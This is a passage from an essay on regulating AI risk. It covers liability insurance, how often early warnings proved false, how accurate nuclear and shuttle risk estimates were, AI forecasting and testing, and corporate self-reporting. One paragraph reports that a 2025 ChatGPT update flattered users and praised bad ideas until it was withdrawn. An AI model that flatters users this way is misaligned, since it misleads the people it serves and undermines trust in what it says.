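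The nuclear comparison is weaker than it first looks. More than 90 American reactors share the cost of the industry's layer of coverage, and a fault in one rarely damages the others. If six AI developers had to provide the same $13 billion, each would owe over $2 billion, possibly just after a disaster had ruined the whole industry's business. The private and industry layers together would cover only about 1.4 percent of a $1 trillion loss.

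Weil opposes copying Price-Anderson because it caps companies' liability. Weil argues that the cap mattered less for nuclear plants because regulators knew how to make them safe. Because nobody can write equivalent rules for AI, Weil concludes that developers should bear as much of the extreme risk as possible. Tran also questions why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that may not clearly produce a public good. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* answers that the government could demand security measures, transparency and payments in return for its guarantee. This is a reasonable bargain if the government settles the terms before companies depend on its money.

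In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are more sceptical of the whole approach. They point to cyber insurance, where insurers have struggled to judge how risky a particular company is. Trout accepts that this will be hard for AI too, but replies that insurers can still charge larger operations more and refuse to cover companies that skip basic precautions. Charging by size could at least discourage a developer from expanding too quickly. But an insurer would need to know which precautions prevent a catastrophe before it could require the right ones, and, like an auditor, it would have no agreed standard to use.

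*Liability and Insurance Comments* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) points out that insurance also gives developers little reason to be careful unless they are liable. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but a revised EU law on defective products covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026.

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a government scheme for risks that no insurer could cover, including extinction. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts. The experts would estimate the risk and predict each other's answers, and they would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy as long as most of the others are honest. But it doesn't reward accuracy, and experts who shared a mistake would be paid for it. The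 fee would really be a tax, because after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate. Its size would also depend on the kind of expert estimate that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

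## How often early warnings have been right

How strict a regulator should be depends partly on how often warnings about new technologies turn out to be right. People who favour precaution tend to think governments mostly ignore early signs of real dangers, while those who prefer to wait tend to think governments too often restrict harmless things because of false alarms.

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published the best-known evidence that governments mostly miss warnings. Its 2001 report covered 14 hazards, including asbestos, to which governments had reacted late. The editors asked industry for cases where governments had acted on a false alarm and received none they considered suitable. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), includes a chapter on false alarms and concludes that these were "few and far between" compared with missed warnings.

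### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In their chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner drew on a study they had published with a colleague six years earlier. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few critics of regulation, in works such as the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*.

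The researchers counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk was not real. To judge the evidence, they relied on international bodies such as the World Health Organization where they could, then on national agencies, and otherwise on their own reading of the journals.

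| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged some high-altitude forests |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Never regulated | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, where critics ignored waste and cost |
| Risk-risk trade-off (reducing one danger increases another) | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which may cause cancer but prevent botulism |
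| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it does not affect people in the same way. The FDA withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved almost no new uses of irradiation until the 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.

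The remaining two false alarms did not involve restrictions on a product. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture planned for extra corn planting because it expected southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the harvest. The blight came back but did far less damage than the year before. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey and one died, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme, which they had linked to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases of the nerve disease, including six deaths.

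Acting on a warning can be reasonable even if the warning turns out to be false. In 1976, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate Americans against swine flu. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the country and cost it $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half the financial cost of a similar pandemic, the programme would have broken even at about a 7 percent chance of one, before counting side effects. Many experts thought the chance was much higher. But one member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the threat was clearer, which would have avoided most of the harm. Other officials thought that distributing it would then take too long.

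### What the count can't establish

In the original study, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) concluded that concern about false alarms is not "a reasonable argument against future application of the precautionary principle". Their result does count against the critics, who presumably chose their best examples of false alarms. If 28 of those examples were real dangers, the critics were often wrong.

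The 88 cases are a list of things critics had complained about, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which regulators act on false alarms. Calculating that rate would require a list of everything regulators had restricted on weak evidence, including minor rules against harmless chemicals that may have annoyed a few manufacturers but never appeared in a book. The agency's own case studies are selective in the opposite direction. The editors and their advisers picked them, and only five of the 34 describe precautionary action, according to the European Environment Agency. Different people assembled the two collections for different purposes, so counting their cases is not a valid way to compare the number of false alarms with the number of missed warnings.

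The two tests also exclude a lot. The Scientific Alliance, in a critique published by Cambridge Network, objects that deciding whether confidence has reached 67 percent is subjective. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, argued in The Washington Times (2004) that false alarms are hard to expose because nobody can demonstrate absolute safety. Hansen and Tickner did not demand proof of absolute safety, but they cited with approval the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which had by then classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer.

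If all 32 undecided cases proved to be false alarms, the total would rise from four to 36 of 88, or 41 percent. Since 2013, some of these cases have come to look more like false alarms and others more like real risks. A review commissioned by the WHO found in 2024 that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer. That year the EU also decided to ban bisphenol A, once the subject of a "baby bottle scare", from most materials that touch food.

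Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made the most serious published criticism of the study. Cox welcomed the attempt to measure false alarms but thought Hansen and colleagues classified risks as "real" too easily. In Cox's view, they sometimes treated an ambiguous statistical association as proof of cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as the true value. Some entries support this criticism. The study lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the FDA considers it generally safe and controlled trials have not consistently reproduced the symptoms people report. Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. In 2013 Hansen and Tickner accepted that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they stood by the main finding.

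I think the biggest gap is elsewhere.

A precaution against a real hazard can still be a costly mistake, but the study's definition of a false alarm excludes such cases.

### A missed warning and a costly precaution

Asbestos is the standard example of a missed warning. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that its dust was harming workers. In 1906 a London doctor told a government committee about an asbestos worker who had died with scarred lungs. These reports would hardly have justified a ban. Stronger evidence came in 1930, when a government study found lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined, but Britain responded with dust controls that covered only part of the industry. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985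 and white asbestos in 1999.

HSE attributes about 5,000 deaths a year in Britain to past asbestos exposure. Officials can count mesothelioma deaths from death certificates, because the disease has few other causes, but they have to estimate asbestos-related lung cancers from studies of exposed workers. A Dutch study estimated that the Netherlands would have spared about 34,000 victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993.

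Germany's retreat from nuclear power is one of the best-documented cases of caution causing harm. The government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power stations to model which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra pollution people breathed would cause about 1,100 deaths a year.

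Both estimates depend on a model of what would otherwise have happened, and nobody can identify the individual Germans who died from the extra pollution. The German study estimated the total cost at $12 billion a year in its 2019 version and €3 billion to €8 billion a year in the version published in 2022. Even the lower figure is large, and the study concluded that only someone who greatly overestimated the danger of a nuclear accident would find the closures worthwhile.

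American reactors that were never built are a weaker example. Hansen and Tickner point out that power companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, largely because of rising costs and slower growth in demand. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Precaution (Of A Sort) Without Principle* claims more broadly that precaution has caused the loss of "tens of thousands of human lives". Establishing that would require a calculation like the German one for each rule.

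Hansen and Tickner found that their four false alarms had mainly economic costs. Germany's reactor closures suggest that this is partly a result of what they counted as a false alarm. The danger of a reactor accident is real, so the closures could not count as one, however many people died from coal smoke as a result.

### A different list gives a different rate

The sociologist Allan Mazur examined how 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971 had turned out. He took them from a collection that Edward Lawless published in 1977. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 (42 percent) were false.

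Lawless made the list before the outcomes of many of these disputes were known, and did not choose cases because they looked like false alarms, so Mazur's figure is more useful than four out of 88, though it covers warnings in general and not only those regulators acted on. Even if the 31 cases were a random sample, the true share of valid warnings could be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent. The sample was not random, because Lawless included only disputes that had attracted public attention.

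Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was valid. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. They were also more often right when they did not appear amid other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT fits these patterns poorly, since she was writing as a journalist at a time when other scares were fresh in people's minds.

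The share of early warnings that proved right will be much lower in a sample that starts from fears about culture. Techdirt's *New Book Highlights How Technology Isn't Killing Society* (2010) describes the writer Nick Bilton's argument that the "techno-apocalypse never comes", which cites past alarms about printing, comic books, television and the microwave. The examples also include the car, although cars now kill more than a million people a year.

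### What this can tell a regulator about AI

A rate like Mazur's gives a regulator a reason not to dismiss a warning about AI just because other warnings proved false. How much the exact rate matters depends on the cost of acting. Suppose a hazard would cause $3 billion of damage if it were real, and a rule would prevent all of it. If the rule cost $100 million, it would be worth adopting if the warning had more than a 3.3 percent chance of being right, so even the lowest rate in Mazur's range would justify it. If the rule cost $2 billion, the warning would need more than a 67 percent chance of being right, and the evidence can't settle whether warnings are right that often.

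The rate applies best to AI warnings that resemble the old ones, such as a claim that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Researchers can test that claim and count the people harmed, as they did with food additives. A warning that a future system could escape human control differs because it concerns a technology that does not exist yet. Mazur's signs give mixed results here too. Many AI warnings come from scientists at recognised institutions, but some rest more on argument than on experiments, and they rarely appear in isolation.

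The historical record is almost useless for judging warnings of human extinction. Every past prediction that humanity was about to die out has been wrong, but nobody would be here to count a correct one.

Studying only successful warnings doesn't show how many equally confident experts were wrong. *Warnings*, a book by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy reviewed by NDU Press (2017), uses past disasters that experts had predicted to examine seven possible future ones, including some connected with AI. Officials can still learn from the past cases why they ignored good advice.

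A random sample would avoid much of this. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, used one to find out whether Europe or the United States regulated risks more strictly. They compiled 2,878 distinct risks from hundreds of published lists, drew 100 at random, and compared the rules for each one every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference in average strictness over the whole period.

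The political scientist David Vogel had used prominent cases to argue that Europe overtook the United States in regulatory strictness after about 1990. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) reported that only 5 percent of their random sample showed this reversal. They attributed their disagreement with Vogel mainly to how each had chosen cases. Their own list was imperfect because it came mostly from English-language academic work. It took a full-time researcher and six part-time assistants about a year to compile.

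Researchers could use Hammitt and colleagues' method to check whether each risk turned out to be real, which the original study did not do. They could collect warnings from the journals, petitions and newspapers of the 1980s, including warnings that regulators ignored and people later forgot, and draw 100 at random. One team would record what regulators did about each warning. A second team, without seeing those records, would judge whether the hazard was real. The resulting percentages would have a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points.

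The researchers would also have to record how much harm each mistake did, because ignoring a hazard like asbestos does far more harm than many false alarms like the one over saccharin. If one warning in 100 concerned a hazard on the scale of asbestos, a random sample of 100 warnings would have a 37 percent chance of including none of them, so the sample should include extra cases where the possible harm was very large. For AI, most of the outcomes are still unknown. Researchers could start a register of specific AI warnings now, before hindsight affects which ones are remembered, and record for each one its date and what would prove it right or wrong.

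## How accurate risk estimates made without a record have been

Masur and Posner recommend that officials publish an estimate of how large a danger is even when they have no loss data. Engineers have published such estimates since the 1950s, and some are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Core melts since 1975

In a core melt, a nuclear reactor's fuel overheats and melts, which can release large amounts of radioactivity. In 1957 American officials polled experts and put the chance of a very severe accident of this kind at about one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The officials admitted nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

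The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used a calculation instead of a poll. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people who spent three years working out how American reactors could fail. They used fault trees to combine failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves with estimates of human error, and concluded that each reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year. American plants had by then run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which by the 3/*n* shortcut ruled out only rates above about 1 in 67 per year.

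American reactors have since run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. If the study was right, the expected number was

5,000 × 1/20,000 = 0.25,

and the chance of at least one was about 22 percent. One melt is four times the expected number, but it could easily be bad luck. The worldwide record is a harder test.

| What counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the study was right |
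|---|---|---|---|
| Melted reactors, United States | 1 in about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| Melted reactors, worldwide | 5 in about 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Accidents, worldwide | 3 in about 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |

The other two accidents were at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted after a tsunami knocked out their backup power. Defenders of the study can leave out Chernobyl because it looked only at American types of reactor. Leaving out Chernobyl and counting Fukushima once gives a rate of about 1 in 10,000. But the Fukushima reactors were an American type that the study covered, and counting three melts as one accident hides the fact that a single cause can destroy several reactors at once. Critics can also add partial melts in other kinds of reactor. Every count in the table gives a rate three to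 five times the study's figure. The study gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction.

The insurers' premiums implied serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. That now looks too pessimistic, since it would have meant about a dozen meltdowns in American reactors. The 1992 review found the insurers' estimate closer to the record than the study's, but it had only about 1,700 American reactor-years of data. Three more decades without an American meltdown have moved the record towards the study's figure, although regulators also made reactors safer after Three Mile Island.

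The study was less accurate about the largest accidents. It put the worst possible property damage at about $14 billion, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor per year. The Fukushima accident happened 36 years after the study. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of compensation and clean-up outside the plant at about 13.5 trillion yen, roughly twice the study's maximum after inflation. The comparison is loose, because three reactors melted down and the compensation covered losses that the study did not count, but the accident still came close to the study's worst case.

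The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost confidence in the estimates fairly quickly. In January 1979 it accepted the findings of an outside review that had praised the general method but criticised the calculations and the executive summary (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1979). According to a history by the commission, the summary presented very low probabilities with more assurance than the limited data allowed.

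Ten weeks later, the accident at Three Mile Island supported the study's finding that small leaks, routine upsets that require a shutdown, and human error mattered more than the sudden break of a very large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. A routine upset shut the reactor down, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The outside reviewers had already complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this finding.

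Critics also find these studies weakest on human error. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that the studies assume workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

### The space shuttle

NASA's managers made a much larger error. The space shuttle Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, and the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

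The shuttle was new, but parts of it had a useful record. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that launched the shuttle. Feynman thought a mature design might fail once in 50 flights, or slightly less than once in 100 with special care. NASA officials answered that those rockets were unmanned, and that the probability of success on a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

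Feynman made a similar estimate for the main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Engineers had fixed many of the faults, so he guessed that there would be at least one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of such a failure was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The managers again put it at 1 in 100,000.

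The shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of losing two or more was about one in a million by the managers' estimate and about 39 percent by the engineers'. A fairer test leaves out Challenger, because Feynman collected the estimates after that accident. NASA lost one shuttle in the 110 flights that followed, almost exactly what the engineers' estimate implied. The match was partly luck, because Columbia was destroyed after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing, rather than by a failure of the rockets or engines.

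In 2011 NASA's analysts used what they had learned since the early shuttle flights to recalculate the chance of losing the crew, and put it at roughly 1 in 10 on those flights, compared with about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. At 1 in 10, NASA would have expected to lose two or three crews in its first 25 flights, and had about a 27 percent chance of losing no more than one. So even the engineers' estimate of the risk may have been ten times too low for the flights NASA had already made.

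Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but managers treated those flights as evidence of safety. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals should not have eroded at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. Someone estimating a risk without a record of accidents depends heavily on near misses like these, and can easily mistake them for evidence of safety.

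### When the analysis may be wrong

Very small estimates have a further problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained with a short piece of probability theory. When an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the result is the chance of a disaster *if the analysis is sound*. The analysis might rest on a mistaken theory, leave something important out of the model, or contain an arithmetical slip. The full probability is therefore

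P(harm) = P(harm given sound analysis) × P(sound) + P(harm given flawed analysis) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks very good, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and we think that even then the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

P(harm) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

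or one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts also make serious mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout fatally injured a Japanese fisherman.

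Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, partly because natural collisions in space had never destroyed the Moon or the visible stars. Their argument had about 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3 percent chance that the argument was flawed. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. If such a disaster had destroyed most planets, only people on the surviving ones would be there to observe it, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found the risk extremely small.

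If the report is flawed, the risk can be much higher than one in a billion but hardly any lower, whereas a flaw behind a 30 percent estimate might just as well mean that the risk is lower. It also follows that the correction barely matters for larger estimates. The same flaw would change the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 for the shuttle by only about one part in 1,000.

Another objection is that no argument is certain, so nobody could show that anything was safe, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody can name a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it looks no more dangerous than holding on to it. They also think experts can reduce the doubt by giving several independent arguments, as physicists did for the Large Hadron Collider. The physicists argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate, and that if they didn't, similar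 black holes would have destroyed dense stars long ago.

The weak point in the method is the chance of harm if the analysis is flawed, because hardly anything constrains it, as Ord and colleagues concede. But a regulator can work out how small that chance would have to be for the conclusion to hold. The chatbot safety case described earlier claimed a risk below 1 in 10 million a year. If there were a 5 percent chance that the experts had overlooked a route to disaster, the claim would hold only if the yearly risk given such an oversight were below about 1 in 500,000. Nobody has evidence that could support such a figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to lawsuits over dangerous experiments, where a judge may hear probabilities with dozens of zeros and has to ask how likely the expert is to be mistaken.

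### Forecasts of AI progress and AI harm

Forecasters disagree widely about the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. It reported that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. At least one of these estimates is badly wrong, but nobody can yet check which.

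In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose shorter-term forecasts researchers can check. The 169 participants included experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections). Both groups thought the AI results that followed were unlikely, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved by 2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
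|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Because the four results are related, they are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four separate misses would be. The forecasters also overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual participants were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

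People who did better on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than people who did worse, so these results don't help a regulator decide whom to believe about extinction.

More recent forecasts have a mixed record. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had been somewhat closer, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. The research group Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. Progress was slower than predicted in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*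 that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI's speedup of AI research might be five months ahead of the scenario if an outside estimate of Anthropic's progress was right.

These forecasts all concern what AI can do, which is only one step towards harm. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent in 2028, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until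 after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, before the institute published the study.

By the experts' own figures, the risk was already nearer 1.5 percent. But when the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters about a similar event, their median estimate was still 0.3 percent. The two groups contained different people, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but the second survey would have given little support to a regulator who had used the first study's 1.5 percent. The forecasters in the second survey also disagreed widely. A quarter gave 0.005 percent or less, and a quarter gave 1 percent or more.

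What happens in 2028 won't show whether the estimate was accurate. Even if the true risk is 1.5 percent, there is a 98.5 percent chance that no such epidemic will happen that year.

### What tests before release have predicted

Governments and developers rely on tests to judge an AI model's dangers before the public uses it. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. If the test was a good measure of danger, o3 should have greatly helped a beginner in a laboratory.

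Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without some of the usual safeguards. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, although the AI group got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

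Forecasters had expected much higher success rates than the trial found. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found that the median forecast was 27 percent success with AI and 12 percent without it. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40 percent with AI and 30 percent without it. Yet their forecasts implied that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate. The match may be luck, but people can misjudge how hard a task is and still have a reasonable idea of how much a tool will help.

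Forecasters expected AI models to reach high test scores later than they did, but expected those scores to translate into practical help in a laboratory too soon. Scores have risen since then. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with a new AI model, all 13 models tested scored between 48 and 61 percent on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, compared with 31 percent for human experts. The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and today's may help beginners more. A regulator would learn much more about this from a repeat of the trial than from another high score.

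Tests can also miss problems that appear as soon as a model is widely used. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT after its tests and a trial with some users had gone well, although a few expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Within days, users were complaining that ChatGPT flattered them and praised terrible ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery.

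Even a well-chosen test can miss rare behaviour, just as a drug trial can miss a rare side effect. AI developers rarely publish both how often a model misbehaved in testing and how often it did so after release, so outsiders can't calculate how reliable the tests are in general.

### Ranking, comparing and setting limits

Past cases best support using these estimates to decide which failures to work on first. Before 1979, American regulators could have prepared reactor operators for small leaks without believing that the chance of a meltdown was exactly 1 in 20,000. A ranking can still leave out the most important danger, as happened when the shuttle engineers' worries did not include the foam. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the harm from different risks over five years, but it is too early to know whether they ranked the right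 risks highest.

Engineers also use the method to compare designs. EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA* describes how the developers of a new reactor used it to improve the balance of its safety systems. The reasoning is sound, because a mistake that affects two designs equally will not change which one scores as safer. But if analysts underestimate human error, they will favour the design that depends more on its operators. There have been too few core melts to check whether the designs that scored better were safer.

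Risk estimates like these are hardest to defend when they are used with absolute limits. The reactor study was off by a factor of three to five after three years of work on machines that engineers understood well, and the shuttle's managers were off by a factor of more than a thousand. An AI developer should therefore not get approval just because it reports a risk of 1 in 10 million. But an estimate of 1 in 100 could be several times too high and still justify a precaution, and a regulator could ask a developer who disputed it to show which step was wrong.

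Regulators can now get such estimates more cheaply by using AI systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that these systems match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Nobody yet knows how well they answer questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", which is the kind an agency faces when deciding whether to adopt a rule. The agency could start by asking several forecasters, human and AI, to predict the outcomes of experiments like the laboratory trial, whose results arrive in months.

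## Whether regulators can rely on what companies report about themselves

Developers produce most of the evidence about their own models. An agency that asks for a risk estimate, a safety case or an incident report therefore depends on the company's records, and so does an auditor. Companies have reasons to leave out bad news. Regulators in other industries have relied on such records for decades, with mixed results.

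### Pollution plans in fourteen states

By the late 1990s, 14 American states had passed laws requiring factories to work out where their toxic waste came from and write a plan to produce less of it. These laws are a demanding test of management-based regulation because a company could write a plan and ignore it. Massachusetts, for example, did not require factories to carry out their plans.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) uses data on just over 31,000 factories to compare how toxic releases changed at factories covered by one of these laws with how they changed at factories in other states. This comparison removes the effects of national trends and of permanent differences between factories. Reported releases fell by about 30 percent more at the covered factories, which were also more likely to change their production to create less waste. The difference lasted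 about six years after a state adopted its law and then disappeared. Perhaps the covered factories found the cheap improvements while writing their first plans and found few in later ones, or perhaps factories elsewhere caught up.

All of these figures come from the companies. The federal Toxics Release Inventory, which collects them, allows factories to estimate their releases instead of measuring them. A factory also has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount, often 10,000 pounds a year. A factory that cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 can stop reporting, and its releases drop to zero in the data although hardly anything has changed. In a 2008 paper, Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

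Misreporting doesn't necessarily undermine the comparison between states. If factories everywhere left out a fifth of their releases, the 30 percent figure would stay the same. It would be wrong only if the laws changed how honestly or carefully factories reported, which could have made it too large or too small. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution, points out that closer monitoring may raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. For example, a factory writing its first plan might discover leaks it had never counted, and the true improvement would then be larger than the reported one.

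Only outside measurements can show whether companies report accurately. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton of Duke University compared the inventory with readings from government air monitors, and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops companies reported. The figures for lead and nitric acid looked especially doubtful. Voluntary reports are probably less reliable. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used the compulsory inventory for their own study because earlier research had found that companies chose strategically which greenhouse gas cuts to disclose to the government.

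Bennear's result is still good evidence that requiring companies to plan can change what they do, at least for a few years. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

### How Boeing checked the 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. The manufacturer pays them, but they have a duty to represent the FAA. American aviation became extremely safe under this arrangement. Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

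In both crashes, false readings from one sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during flight tests in 2016. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing the change. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not.

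Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. A House committee found that several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

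Most of the facts the FAA needed therefore existed, but they stayed inside Boeing or reached the wrong part of the agency. The agency needed engineers who understood the whole system well enough to ask what had changed, and the representatives needed to be able to answer without fearing for their careers. More paperwork would not have met either need. In 2020 Congress barred manufacturers from interfering with these representatives and extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff.

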